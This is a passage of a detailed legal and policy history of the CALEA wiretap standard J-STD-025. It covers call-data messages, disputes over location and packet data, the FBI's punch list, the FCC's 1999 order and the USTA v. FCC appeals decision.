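Suppose agents have a Title III order for a subscriber at (202) 555-0000, who calls a friend at (202) 555-1111. One of TIA's examples traces such a call step by step:

| What happens | What the agents receive |
|---|---|
| The subject picks up the telephone | A CCOpen message, which tells them which content channel will carry the call |
| He dials the friend's number | No message yet |
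| The switch routes the call | An Origination message with the digits he dialed and the number called |
| The friend answers | An Answer message |
| The subject keys in 1234567 | No message |
| The subject hangs up | A Release message when the call ends and a CCClose message when the content channel closes |

For an incoming call, a TerminationAttempt message with the caller's number takes the place of Origination. The agents receive it even if nobody answers.

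The Origination message solved one of the problems the FBI had reported to Congress in 1994. When a subject speed-dials by pressing only #12, the message gives both #12 and the full number the switch looked up for it.

The standard, however, defines no message for reporting the seven digits that the subject keys in after his friend answers. The same is true of any digits keyed in after a call is answered, whether they are an account number or the number a calling-card user wants to reach. Agents with a Title III order can still hear the tones on the content channel and decode them, but agents with only a pen register order don't get the digits.

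The data channel also doesn't report some other actions by the subject. In another of TIA's examples, he puts a call on hold and later retrieves it, and the agents receive no message for either step. Several punch list items dealt with such gaps.

### A forwarded call

Now suppose the subject forwards unanswered calls to a second person, who in turn forwards her calls to a third. Somebody at 555-1111 calls the subject:

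| What happens | What the agents receive |
|---|---|
| The call reaches the subject's switch | A TerminationAttempt message with the caller's number, and a CCOpen message |
| The subject does not answer, and the switch forwards the call to 555-2222 | A Redirection message with the number 555-2222 |
| The second person's service forwards the call to 555-3333 | No message |
| The third person answers | An Answer message that does not say who answered |
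| The call ends | A Release message and a CCClose message |

J-STD-025 requires access to any call that the subject of a wiretap redirects. Agents can listen to the whole conversation, even though the subject takes no part in it and may be making another call at the same time. For these calls, the standard gave agents everything the House Judiciary Committee had said CALEA should cover, and arguably more than agents had on the old telephone network.

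The call data is less complete. The last number the agents receive is 555-2222, but the person talking is at 555-3333. Someone else's telephone service forwarded the call the second time, so the subject's carrier may not know about it. The Answer message has a field for the number of the person who answered, but the carrier fills it in only if it knows the number. A Title III agent may learn from the conversation who is speaking, but an agent with only a pen register order would probably conclude that the call ended at 555-2222.

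### Definitions built on telephone numbers

CALEA left the four terms in its definition of call-identifying information undefined. TIA defined each of them as a telephone number:

| Term | Definition in the standard | An example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | "the number of the party initiating a call" | Where the caller is |
| Destination | "the number of the party to which a call is being made" | A busy tone, which shows that the call did not get through |
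| Direction | "the number to which a call is re-directed," or the number it came from | The button the subject presses to put a call on hold |
| Termination | "the number of the party ultimately receiving a call" | The moment when someone drops out of a conference call |

A carrier that follows these definitions must report numbers, but not signals that show what is happening to a call without containing a number. This reading of the statute is natural for a simple call between two telephones, but less so for a conference call, where an investigator who has all the numbers still may not know who was on the line at a given moment. The statute refers to "signaling information" as well as dialing, but under the standard's definitions, signaling adds little to dialing. In 2002 the FCC replaced these definitions with broader ones.

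Under these definitions, the party called in a calling-card call could be either the card company or the friend. TIA's *Reply Comments of the Telecommunications Industry Association* (1998), filed with the FCC, took the narrower view that digits dialed after a call connects are not call-identifying information. Even if they were, TIA argued, they would not be reasonably available, because a carrier generally has no reason to detect digits that it does not use to route the call.

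That argument depended on the other important definition in J-STD-025, that of "reasonably available" information. Carriers must provide call-identifying information only if it is reasonably available, and the original standard limited this to information "present at an Intercept Access Point (IAP) for call processing purposes." The information must be present at an IAP, and it must be there for call processing, and each condition narrows the carrier's duty.

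Call-identifying information must be present at an access point; information elsewhere in the network does not count, even if the carrier could easily fetch it. TIA added that carriers need not modify their network protocols solely to pass call-identifying information along. According to the FCC, the Justice Department and the FBI objected that the standard did not specify where the access points had to be, so a carrier or manufacturer could choose points where little information was present. The cellular association answered that a carrier that tried this would violate the standard and lose the safe harbor.

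The government had the stronger argument, at least on the wording. The standard requires an access point to provide the "reasonably available" information about the subject's calls, and it defines reasonably available information as whatever is present at an access point. This definition is circular, so a violation would be hard to prove. In practice the risk was probably modest, because a switch needs most of the numbers in question to operate.

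The information must also be present for call processing, meaning that the network uses it to handle the call. The tones a subject sends after the other party answers fail this condition because the switch treats them as sound. The government told the FCC that a carrier's business purpose for collecting information was irrelevant. TIA replied that carriers build networks to serve customers, not to gather evidence, so their business needs directly affect what is reasonably available to them. The House committee's explanation of "reasonably available" partly supports TIA, but under TIA's definition the companies' own engineering choices largely determined how much information the police could get. The FCC changed the definition in 1999.

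### Why the standard covers location and packet data

Although J-STD-025 was narrow, it included the two capabilities that the privacy groups objected to. Neither the number-based definitions nor a wish to save money would lead a reader to expect them.

The messages reporting that a mobile subscriber has placed, answered or ended a call include a field for the telephone's location. The carrier fills it in when the location is reasonably available at the access point and the agency has authority to receive it. A telephone's location is not a telephone number, so it does not fit any of the standard's four definitions. TIA allowed for it by stating that not everything delivered to law enforcement is call content or call-identifying information.

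Industry probably included location because the FBI wanted it and it was cheap to provide. A cellular network must identify the cell a telephone is in before it can connect a call, so carriers already had the information. They also had a legal reason to include it. CALEA's exception for location under a pen register order would be unnecessary if location could never be call-identifying information, so a standard that omitted location would have given the FBI a strong argument before the FCC.

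The standard's location provision looks like a compromise. According to RCR Wireless, the privacy advocate Jerry Berman complained that the FBI was demanding location "whenever a cellular phone is turned on." Under the standard, carriers report location mainly at the beginning and end of calls. At other times they report only that a phone has obtained service from another carrier or in another service area. Privacy groups thought this was still too much, because police had not been able to follow a suspect's movements by tapping an ordinary telephone.

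Packet data was a harder problem. A packet network breaks a communication into small blocks, each with a header containing its address, and sends them separately. Section 103 requires carriers to enable the interception of "all wire and electronic communications" and makes no exception for packet communications. If J-STD-025 had omitted them, carriers would have had no safe harbor for the packet services the Act covered. The standard therefore lists packet services that a carrier can make available for interception, including text messages, paging and Internet Protocol services.

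The standard has carriers deliver packets to the law enforcement agency largely unchanged. Carriers may repackage them for transport or remove information that the agency is not authorized to receive, but they need not interpret protocols they do not process themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology objected that this would give the police the content of a message along with its address. Industry believed that carriers could not separate the two, which the Center called an "untested assumption."

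TIA answered that packet networks use layered protocols, in which each layer treats everything it receives from the layer above, including that layer's addresses, as content. A carrier that provides only the lowest layer moves a stream of bits and has no reason to look inside it. To extract an address, the carrier would first have to recognize where a packet begins, which could mean watching every circuit all the time, and then work through the layers. Existing networks often could not do this, and carriers had no business reason to add the ability.

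This argument is good for a carrier that only supplies the line but much weaker for one that runs the packet service, which has to read each packet's address to deliver it. TIA conceded that X.25, an older packet protocol, uses separate messages to set up and end a connection, but denied that this made those messages reasonably available on their own. J-STD-025 did not require carriers that could separate addresses from content to do so. An officer with only a pen register order might therefore receive the text of a message that the law allowed him to read only with a Title III order.

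## The challenges to the standard and the FCC's 1999 order

The FCC received three petitions about J-STD-025 within four months of the standard's publication. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) filed first, on March 26, 1998, according to the FCC's *Public Notice* (1998), which invited comments on the petitions. CDT objected to the standard's provisions on location and packet data, and argued that CALEA did not require the extra capabilities the FBI wanted. It asked the FCC to delay CALEA indefinitely while a narrower standard was developed.

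The Justice Department and the FBI filed the next day. They asked the FCC to add the nine punch list capabilities by rule, effective 18 months after its decision, and to leave J-STD-025 in force until then. TIA filed on April 2 and asked the FCC to decide whether the standard required too much or too little, suspend enforcement in the meantime, allow at least 24 months for compliance, and send any redrafting back to TIA's subcommittee.

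AT&T Wireless and two of its suppliers, Lucent and Ericsson, separately asked for about two more years, because any change to the standard might force the suppliers into an expensive redesign. In September 1998 the FCC agreed that carriers could not reasonably comply by October and moved the deadline to June 30, 2000. It published its preliminary views on the dispute that autumn and its final order in August 1999.

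### What each side wanted changed

The Department of Justice press release *DOJ, FBI Seek to Improve Telecom Industry Standards on CALEA* (1998) gives three examples of what the government thought the standard left out. In the first, a prisoner's girlfriend connects him to his criminal associates by conference call and then hangs up, and the police lose the rest of the conversation. In the second, a suspect uses the flash feature to switch between two calls, and the police can't tell whom he is talking to. In the third, a suspect makes a call through an 800 calling-card number, and the police don't learn the number he is really calling.

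The department said it wanted to preserve its surveillance powers, not expand them. According to the FCC's 1998 summary of its filings, it argued that CALEA was meant to make the technical ability of the police match their legal authority. On this view, it did not matter whether agents had been able to get a particular signal in the past. This argument is hard to reconcile with FBI director Freeh's assurance to Congress that the police would get "no more and no less" than before.

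AT&T replied that the government had shown only that the new capabilities would be useful, not that the Act required them. BellSouth said call-identifying information meant only the numbers of the calling and called parties. CDT worried that every signal the FCC added to the category would lose some of its legal protection, because the police can get call-identifying information on the low showing required for a pen register order.

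The other three privacy groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), went further than CDT. Their *EFF/EPIC/ACLU Comments to FCC* (1998) asked the agency to reject both J-STD-025 and the punch list and to start again in a public proceeding.

### The nine capabilities and their cost

The FCC had little to go on when it first considered what the punch list would cost. Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth complained in 1998 that it did the agency little good to hear that a feature would be "difficult" or "expensive," and asked for numbers. Five manufacturers then estimated what they would earn by selling carriers the necessary software and some of the hardware. The FCC used their combined figures in its 1999 order:

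| Capability | What the police would get | Estimated revenue | FCC's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of conference calls | Everyone's conversation on a conference call the subject sets up, even while he is on hold or after he hangs up | $37 million | Accepted, except after he hangs up |
| Party hold, join and drop | A message when someone joins or leaves a conference call, or goes on or off hold | $64 million | Accepted |
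| Subject-initiated dialing and signaling | A message when the subject uses a feature such as call forwarding or call waiting | $35 million | Accepted |
| In-band and out-of-band signaling | A message when the network sends the subject a signal, such as ringing or a busy tone | $57 million | Accepted in part |
| Timing information | A time stamp on each message, and delivery within a fixed time | $20 million | Accepted, with looser limits |
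| Surveillance status | Regular confirmation that the wiretap is working on the right line | $37 million | Refused |
| Continuity check tone | A tone on the content channel while the line is idle, to show that the connection works | $3 million | Refused |
| Feature status | A notice when the subject adds or drops a service such as call waiting | $40 million | Refused |
| Dialed digit extraction | The digits the subject keys in after reaching another carrier's service | $121 million | Accepted |
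| Total | | $414 million | |

The manufacturers expected to earn $916 million from the core standard. The six punch-list items that the FCC accepted added $334 million, or about 36 percent. Wireless carriers had more reason to complain than wireline companies, because the full punch list came to 67 percent of the core standard's cost for wireless carriers and 32 percent for wireline companies.

Carriers called the estimates too low because they left out the carriers' own engineering and installation. GTE expected J-STD-025 alone to cost more than $400 million on its wireline network, and SBC expected $326 million. Together they expected to spend more than the $569 million that the manufacturers hoped to earn from all wireline carriers. The government called the estimates too high because they reflected list prices, which manufacturers often cut by as much as 65 percent, and because it would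 reimburse carriers for changes to some older equipment. The United States Telephone Association answered that nobody had produced evidence of discounts.

SBC's figures give the government some support on the punch list itself. The company estimated that adding it would raise wireline costs only from $326 million to $340 million.

The FCC considered the manufacturers' figures a reasonable guide, though they did not cover everything carriers would spend. It then compared each item's cost with the cost of the core standard and of the whole punch list. For every item it accepted, it concluded that the cost was "not so exorbitant as to require automatic exclusion."

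This is a weak test for a statute that calls for cost-effective methods and low costs for residential customers. An item can cost 4 percent as much as the core standard and still be a wasteful way to get the information. The FCC did not work out what any item would add to a household's telephone bill, and in 2000 the appeals court criticized its reasoning on both cost and privacy. Ameritech had proposed rejecting any item that cost more than 5 percent as much as the core standard, which would have excluded dialed digit extraction, the party messages and the network signals. The FCC correctly called this limit arbitrary but never said what cost would be too high.

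### What counts as reasonably available

Carriers have to supply call-identifying information only if it is "reasonably available" to them, so much of the punch list depended on what that phrase meant. The cellular association told the FCC that a ruling on what carriers could reasonably provide might settle the whole dispute, according to RCR Wireless' *Law Enforcement Gives Legal Justification for Punch List*.

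J-STD-025 covered only information present at an intercept access point for call processing. The government wanted to include information anywhere in the parts of the network that let a subscriber make, receive or direct calls, as long as the carrier could retrieve it without unreasonably affecting how the network handled calls. The FCC found the industry's definition too narrow and the government's too broad. It kept the requirement that the information be present at an access point but replaced the words about call processing with a condition that the carrier be able to supply the information without being "unduly burdened with network modifications."

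The government could now ask for signals that pass through an access point even if the switch does not act on them. Carriers got the FCC to count cost as part of availability, though the government had insisted that availability was purely technical. But the FCC did not say when a burden becomes undue. It also let carriers decide where to put their access points, so the order did not resolve the government's complaint that a carrier could choose points where little information was present.

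The FCC made a similar compromise on how quickly messages must reach the police:

| | Government's request | TIA's offer | FCC's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for delivery | 3 seconds | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Share of messages that must meet it | 99 percent | 95 percent | 95 percent |
| Accuracy of the time stamp | 100 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds |
| When the clock starts | When the access point receives the information | When the delivery equipment detects it | When the access point receives the information |

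The FCC used TIA's numbers but the government's starting point, which matters because the delivery equipment might not detect a message until well after the access point received it. The FCC thought the government's figures were too strict and possibly too expensive for some network designs. Its rule allows one message in 20 to miss the limit and sets no limit on how late that message may be. The government had given the example of a kidnapping, in which a number that arrives after the call ends may be of little use. Sprint PCS said it already delivered various kinds of call-identifying information within four to six seconds, so at least one carrier could probably meet the eight-second limit without difficulty.

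The FCC's legal reasoning on timing was less convincing than the result. It held that a time stamp is itself call-identifying information because agents need it to tell apart calls made at about the same time, but a time stamp does not show where a call came from or went. The FCC also relied on section 103, which requires carriers to deliver call-identifying information promptly and in a way that ties it to the right call. Those requirements would have been enough. TIA disputed the definition but did not oppose a time limit.

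### Signals that identify a call

Bell Atlantic argued that "origin," "direction," "destination" and "termination" refer to places in the network. On this reading, the termination of a call would be the number called, and a message reporting that someone had dropped out of a conference would not be call-identifying information. The FCC disagreed and treated the four words as also covering events during a call.

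The FCC said that the message sent when someone joins a conference call appears to identify the origin of a communication, and that the message sent when someone drops out appears to identify its termination. It described a hold as a temporary origin, a temporary termination or a redirection, without choosing among them. The FCC made a better practical argument that, without these messages, agents listening to a conference call could not tell who was talking to whom. It added that the messages could help agents avoid listening to people who were not talking to the subject.

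AT&T objected that a party message shows only that someone is connected, not that he is listening. It had reviewed the wiretapping cases and found no decision in which the point was at issue. TIA said the standard already reported most cases of a party joining or dropping off a call, so it mainly lacked reports of holds. The government replied that the existing messages could miss a change of parties if a manufacturer used one call identity for several legs of a call.

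The government had a good historical argument for access to the subject's own signals. On an analog line, agents could detect a press of the flash hook from a change in the electrical signal, but digital switching had removed that ability. The FCC also worried that if a subject switched to a waiting call without the agents knowing, they might attach one caller's number to another caller's conversation. TIA answered that the standard already reported the results of most such actions, and that the punch list would add only the identity of the keys pressed. BellSouth thought reports of the subject's signals would duplicate the party messages. The government said that much of the subject's signaling did not change who was connected, and that parties could join or leave without any signal from him.

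In 1998 the FCC said that some signals a network sends to the subject, such as a notice of waiting voicemail, were call-identifying information, and asked which ones carriers should have to report. TIA warned that hundreds of features in modern switches produced signals, and that reporting them all would require changes throughout the system. The FCC required carriers to report signals such as ringing and busy tones, which let the subject know what has happened to a call, but not signals used only to control the network. Carriers also argued that a notice of waiting voicemail belonged to an information service, which CALEA does not cover, but the FCC's final rule lists a message light as an example of a covered signal.

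None of these items covers a signal that stays inside the customer's equipment. For example, if a telephone's hold button sends nothing to the network, the carrier has nothing to report.

Conference calls raised a different question because the police wanted the conversation itself, which requires a Title III order. Section 103 covers communications to or from a subscriber's "equipment, facilities, or services." The government argued that the conferencing service belongs to the subscriber even after he leaves the call, because he pays for it. TIA said this would let the police listen far beyond the people and places for which they had shown probable cause.

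The FCC made the carrier's duty depend on whether the subject still had a circuit open to the call. The circuit stays open while the subject is on hold, so the carrier must deliver what the others say. The carrier need not deliver anything said after the subject hangs up, because he no longer has an open circuit. In 1998 the FCC had been prepared to require more when a call stayed routed through the subscriber's facilities. Under the final rule, agents tapping the girlfriend's line in the Justice Department's example would still lose the prisoner's conversation when she hung up.

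Agents can listen to a "meet me" conference, in which the parties dial in to a shared bridge, only if they have a Title III order covering the bridge. The rule also excludes side conversations, so if one of the other parties takes a separate call on call waiting, the carrier does not have to deliver it.

### Three ways to check a wiretap

The government wanted three capabilities to help it make sure that a wiretap was catching everything. A surveillance status message would confirm, at intervals of one to 24 hours, that the tap was still running on the right subject. A continuity tone would sound on the content channel whenever the line was idle, so silence at those times would mean a broken connection. Agents would receive a feature status message when the subject added a feature such as three-way calling, because they might then need to order more channels.

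The government based all three on CALEA's statement that a carrier "shall ensure" that its equipment can do what section 103 requires. It argued that a carrier can't ensure this without checking its taps. Agents could run such checks themselves on an analog line, but digital switching kept them from reaching the point of interception. If a tap failed without anyone noticing, evidence could be permanently lost.

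The FCC replied that carriers must ensure their equipment is capable of interception, but do not have to prove continually that it is working. None of the three capabilities would deliver a communication or identify the origin, direction, destination or termination of one. The FCC thought all three could be useful, but said there were other ways to do the same work. An agency could ask a carrier to check a tap, for example, or use a subpoena to find out which features a subject had. Carriers could also offer the capabilities voluntarily or for payment.

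The continuity tone was the cheapest item on the list at $3 million, so cost did not decide the issue. The FCC was right about the wording of the Act, but its answer left a practical gap, because a manual check shows only that a tap was working at that moment. If the tap fails an hour later, agents may not know that they missed a call.

The government had also asked the FCC to limit the number of technical formats that carriers could use to deliver information, because it feared having to buy equipment for scores of them. The FCC thought the government had dropped this request, but rejected it anyway. It noted that an assistant attorney general had written in February 1998 that CALEA did not require a single delivery interface.

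### Telephone numbers and bank codes

Dialed digit extraction was the most expensive item and the hardest to reconcile with the legal line between content and call-identifying information. Suppose a local telephone company has received a pen register order for a suspect who uses a calling card:

1. The suspect dials the 800 number of a long-distance company. The local switch routes the call and reports the 800 number to the police.
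2. The long-distance company answers. As far as the local switch is concerned, the call is complete, and from then on it only carries sound.
3. The suspect keys in his friend's number. The tones pass through the local switch like any other sound, and the long-distance company decodes them and connects him.

Engineers call the digits in the last step post-cut-through digits. If the suspect had called his bank and keyed in his account number, the local switch would have handled the tones the same way. A pen register order lets the police collect the friend's number but not the account number.

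EPIC, EFF and the ACLU argued that the digits travel over the local carrier's content channel, so the law should treat them as content. TIA and several carriers said that for the local carrier, the call ends at the long-distance company, so digits dialed after that do not identify its destination. The government answered that digits used to complete a call identify its destination whichever company uses them. It said that without them, agents might learn which long-distance company a drug dealer used but not who his supplier was.

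The FCC agreed with the government that some of these digits are call-identifying information. It also found them reasonably available under its new definition. The remaining question was how the police should get them. Industry offered three alternatives to the government's plan:

| Method | Who proposed it | FCC's view |
|---|---|---|
| Get a Title III order and take the digits from the local carrier's content channel | Personal Communications Industry Association | Requires probable cause for information that should need only a pen register order |
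| Serve a pen register order on the long-distance company | Personal Communications Industry Association | Slow if the caller uses several companies, and shifts costs to the police |
| Get a pen register order, take the local carrier's content channel and decode the tones with police equipment | Ameritech and BellSouth | Gives the police the conversation without a Title III order, and shifts costs to them |
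| Have the local carrier decode the digits and send them over the data channel | Justice Department and FBI | Adopted |

The FCC assumed that a pen register order is enough when it objected to the Title III method. Such an order is enough for the friend's number, but the carrier would deliver a mixture of telephone numbers and private codes, and requiring a higher showing for the mixture would not be unreasonable.

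Getting the digits from the long-distance company looks best for privacy, because that company uses the friend's number to route the call and can presumably tell which digits are a telephone number. The FCC objected that this method would shift the duty to protect privacy from carriers to the police. This is hard to follow, since a long-distance company is also a carrier and has the same duty under section 103. Delay was the better objection, because the police would have to find out which company the suspect had reached, serve an order on it, and then perhaps do the same with the next company. The government also said that the digits would often be unavailable this way.

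The method that Ameritech and BellSouth favored was probably the worst for privacy, because it would send whole conversations to officers who had no authority to hear them. The Justice Department itself warned of that risk. It also said that decoding tones at police facilities could cost law enforcement as much as $20 million a year, which would take about six years to add up to the $121 million that manufacturers expected to charge. The two figures measure different things, but the FCC could have compared them more closely before concluding that it was unclear whether any alternative would be much cheaper. AirTouch, a wireless carrier, cited a vendor's estimate of about $1,000 for each extraction, or roughly $200,000 for a system that could run 200 wiretaps at once.

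The adopted method keeps the conversation from officers with a pen register order, but not the bank codes. The government said that carriers would ideally separate telephone numbers from other digits, but must deliver all the digits until they could. The FCC admitted that it was concerned about privacy, and required the police to limit their search of the data channel to call-identifying information. Its method therefore relied on the police to protect privacy, which it had criticized in two of industry's methods.

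### Location and packet data

The privacy groups lost their challenge to the location requirement. CDT argued that the words "origin" and "destination" have obvious meanings unrelated to a telephone's location, and that the Act's history showed Congress had not meant to require location information. It added that a mobile telephone reveals more than a fixed one, because the person using it is almost always the subscriber. EPIC, EFF and the ACLU pointed out that J-STD-025 was inconsistent, since it defined origin and destination as telephone numbers but also required location.

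The FCC found that the location of the cell site at the beginning and end of a call identifies the call's origin or destination. It agreed with the government that CALEA's exception for pen register orders does not remove location from the category of call-identifying information. The exception only means that the police need some other authority to get it. The FCC also reasoned that an agency could usually look up the address of a fixed telephone from its number, so a cell site's location gave the agency roughly what it could already learn about calls from fixed telephones.

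The comparison is fair for a single call but less so for a series, because the cell sites from a day's calls can show where someone has been, while a fixed telephone always gives the same address. The New York City Police Department wanted more than the cell site because it feared that carriers would refuse to help find a telephone more precisely even when a court had authorized it. The FCC declined to require anything more out of concern for privacy, but said agencies could still seek legal authority for it in particular cases.

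In this ruling, the FCC required carriers to report two points per call and expressly refused to require tracking. CDT (2009) later overstated the ruling by describing it as approval of a proposal to turn wireless telephones into tracking devices.

The FCC agreed with much of the privacy groups' argument about packet data but gave them little of what they wanted. In its 1998 notice, the FCC had written that a carrier would seem to violate CALEA if it gave the police both content and call-identifying information when they had authority only for call-identifying information. In 1999 it found that J-STD-025 raised "significant technical and privacy concerns" for this reason. It still let carriers deliver whole packets under the standard, and required them to have that capability by September 30, 2001. It asked TIA to study the problem and report on a permanent solution by September 30, 2000.

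The government had argued that officers with a pen register order could not legally record or decode the content, and that a pen register on an analog telephone had always given them access to the whole line. The FCC likewise relied on the law to protect people in the interim, noting that the police could not use the content in court. But that rule does little to protect the privacy of a person whose e-mail an officer has already read. CDT had also warned that Title III's duty to minimize interception does not apply to pen registers.

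The privacy groups disagreed on a remedy. EPIC, EFF and the ACLU wanted the FCC to set no packet requirements until carriers could protect privacy. CDT wanted the FCC to declare at once, before carriers had built their networks, that they must separate addresses from content.

The FCC said it lacked the information to write technical rules, and it was probably right about Internet traffic. But it also noted that on some packet systems, such as frame relay and X.25, the carrier gets the address separately. It could have required separation on those systems while TIA studied the others.

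### The parts nobody challenged

The FCC examined only the 11 disputed capabilities and left the rest of J-STD-025 alone. EPIC, EFF and the ACLU objected that this shielded an industry document from public scrutiny, weakened the FCC's authority over the process, and conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules.

The FCC answered that section 107(b) requires it to resolve the specific disputes that petitioners raise. In April 1998 it had invited comments on the scope of CALEA's requirements, and nobody had identified any other deficiency. Reopening the whole standard would also have delayed the equipment. The FCC's reading of the statute is reasonable. The three groups had asked it to reject the whole standard but, by the FCC's account, had not named a specific fault in the undisputed parts.

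Still, a lack of objections is weak evidence that a technical document is sound. The three groups' comments list one technical consultant, while the companies had engineers who had worked on the standard for almost three years. The FCC also made an exception to its limit when it rewrote the definition of "reasonably available," which was not one of the 11 capabilities, explaining that its 1998 proposals had raised the issue.

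The FCC applied the same principle to other kinds of carriers. Under the Personal Communications Industry Association's paging standard, a carrier complied by giving the police a duplicate of the suspect's pager. The New York police wanted more information. No one had filed a petition against the paging standard, so the FCC said it had nothing to resolve.

### Returning the draft to TIA

The FCC decided what the standard must contain, then sent it back to TIA's subcommittee TR45.2 to write the technical requirements. The government opposed this because it expected delay, and said the FCC had the expertise to write the requirements itself. TIA thought the FCC lacked the experience and resources. The FCC concluded that doing the work itwould take longer, because it would still have to rely heavily on the subcommittee.

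The FCC first proposed a deadline of 180 days. TIA said it could produce a draft ready for a vote in that time, but not an approved standard. US West thought approval under ANSI's rules might take more than a year. The FCC allowed seven months, until March 30, 2000, and said another interim standard would be enough, so TIA did not have to go through ANSI.

Carriers had to provide the six new capabilities by September 30, 2001. TIA had asked for a date no earlier than mid-2003. The government had suggested 18 months after the revised standard, which is what the FCC allowed. The final rules present J-STD-025 as one way for a carrier to meet its general duties under CALEA, so carriers could still choose not to follow it. But under the same rules, carriers "shall provide" the six capabilities that the FCC had added.

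TIA had invited the FCC's engineers to take part in the redrafting and encouraged privacy groups and the police to join. The FCC kept its engineers out so that it could stay impartial if someone challenged the result. It noted that law enforcement agencies were voting members of the subcommittee. But according to its own history of J-STD-025, no police agency could vote when TIA adopted the standard in 1997. By letting TIA use the interim procedure again, the FCC left open the possibility that only companies would vote on the revision. The companies had less room to leave out capabilities this time, because the police could compare the new text with a list in a federal rule.

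## What the court decided in USTA v. FCC

In November 1999 the telephone industry and the privacy groups challenged the FCC's order in the federal appeals court in Washington, as CDT later recalled. The court heard the case, *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, on May 17, 2000, and decided it on August 15. Judge Tatel wrote the opinion for all three judges. The court upheld the parts of the order on location and packet data. It vacated, or canceled, the FCC's decision to add four of the punch list capabilities and sent that part of the order back for the agency to reconsider.

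### Carriers and privacy groups on one side

The United States Telecom Association and the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association petitioned for review jointly with CDT. EPIC, EFF and the ACLU also petitioned, and the court heard the petitions together. Jerry Berman, who had complained that the FBI wanted to track people through their cell phones, appears on the same brief as the trade associations' lawyers.

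The alliance was unusual because its members disagreed about J-STD-025 itself. According to RCR Wireless' *CTIA, USTA, privacy groups appeal CALEA*, industry thought the standard was sufficient, while the privacy groups thought it went too far. Both thought the FCC should not have added to it.

TIA, which had written the standard, intervened along with the Personal Communications Industry Association, Sprint PCS and US West. They concentrated on dialed digit extraction, the most expensive item on the list. The Personal Communications Industry Association's president, Jay Kitchen, had complained in RCR Wireless' *FCC SIDES WITH FBI IN ISSUING CALEA RULES* that it cost double any other item, and the manufacturers' estimates put it at nearly double the next most expensive.

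The petitioners challenged six capabilities. Two of them, location and packet data, had been in J-STD-025 from the start. The FCC had added the other four from the punch list: dialed digit extraction, party messages for conference calls, the subject's own signals, and the network's signals to the subject. Nobody challenged the other two punch list items the FCC had added, on conference calls and timing, or its decision to reject the remaining three. The petitioners argued that some of the disputed information was not call-identifying information, and that the FCC had failed to protect privacy and control costs.

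The cellular industry had put location in the standard, but by CDT's account, the cellular association's joint petition with CDT challenged the requirement. RCR Wireless' *D.C. Appeals Court issues CALEA opinion* reported that privacy groups, not the wireless industry, had opposed it. The association may have signed on to CDT's argument in return for help against the punch list, but this is a guess.

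### A definition the court found ambiguous

The petitioners' broadest argument was that "call-identifying information" means only telephone numbers, which would have put location and all four punch list items outside the Act. Tatel applied *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a Supreme Court decision on how judges should treat an agency's reading of a statute, to this argument. Under *Chevron*, a court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question and, if so, applied that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the words differently.

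Several features of the Act suggested that Congress may have meant more than telephone numbers. Congress used the words "telephone number" elsewhere in CALEA and could have used them here. The definition covers "signaling" as well as "dialing" information. The exception for location under a pen register order would have no purpose if the category contained only numbers.

Tatel then rejected four arguments on the other side:

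| What the petitioners relied on | Why it did not settle the question |
|---|---|
| The House Judiciary Committee's report describes the category in terms of numbers and excludes tones that signal the recipient's own equipment | The report says only that the signals "typically" identify numbers, and one passage apparently concerns an earlier version of the bill |
| The 1986 privacy statute defines pen registers and trap and trace devices as recording numbers | CALEA neither refers to those definitions nor copies them |
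| J-STD-025 defines all four key terms as telephone numbers | The authors of an industry standard cannot show what Congress intended |
| *Smith v. Maryland* denied constitutional protection to dialed numbers, not to other information | Nothing shows that Congress meant to follow that distinction, and callers also voluntarily give the company much of the disputed information |

The argument from the 1986 statute was probably the best of these. The petitioners said it made no sense for Congress to require carriers to build a capability that surveillance law barred the government from using. Tatel called this argument interesting but insufficient. He could have added that many agents have more than a pen register order. An agent with a Title III order may already listen to the call, so a message showing who is on hold gives her little information beyond what she is already authorized to learn.

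The FCC and the Justice Department asked the court to find the Act's definition ambiguous and defer to the FCC's reading. They did not claim that the Act clearly covered every disputed capability. The court agreed that the definition was ambiguous.

### Four capabilities without an explanation

The court decided the punch list issue without reaching the question of deference. It relied on the rule that an agency must explain its decision well enough for judges to see that it was reasoned. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made.

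The FCC had said that each capability would give the police call-identifying information, but had not explained why. Tatel listed what the FCC had counted as an "origin": the number of an incoming caller, the tone announcing a second call, the joining of that call to the first, and a party's return from hold. "Termination" covered even more, including the number called, a party's departure from a conference, a busy signal and ringing. The Act requires the information to identify the termination of "each communication," and the FCC had not shown how a ringing tone does that.

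The FCC had practical arguments for the signals, but a signal can be useful to the police without identifying where a call came from or went.

Judge Tatel acknowledged that the FCC might be able to explain its decision satisfactorily. The ruling therefore left open the possibility that the Act covered the four capabilities, and the FCC restored them all in 2002.

### Industry's first turn

Tatel wrote that the missing explanation was particularly serious because Congress gave industry "the first crack" at developing standards and let the FCC alter them only if it found them deficient. The FCC had added capabilities that did not fit the standard's number-based definitions without saying what was wrong with those definitions. Allowing that would weaken the role Congress expected industry to play.

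Whether the standard lacked a capability that section 103 requires depends on the definitions, so pointing to missing capabilities would not have been enough for the FCC to show a deficiency. If "termination" means the number of the person who answers, for example, industry was right to leave out busy signals. The FCC had to show what was wrong with the definition before it could call the omission a deficiency. It had done so for "reasonably available," where it called industry's definition too narrow, but not for the four terms that define call-identifying information.

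The court's reading goes somewhat beyond the wording of section 107(b), which lets a person who "believes" that a standard is deficient petition the FCC for a rule but does not expressly require the FCC to find a deficiency itself. The reading is still reasonable, because otherwise any petitioner's mistaken belief would let the FCC replace the standard, and the safe harbor would be worth much less to carriers that had built equipment to meet it. The FCC accepted the limit. Its *Order on Remand* (2002) describes the court as holding that the agency had not satisfied section 107(b) because it had identified no deficiency in industry's use of the four terms.

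An agency working under a law like CALEA must therefore identify a specific defect in an industry standard before rewriting it. Showing that another standard would be better is not enough. This gives companies some protection against overreach, because the police cannot get a new capability just by persuading the agency that it would help them.

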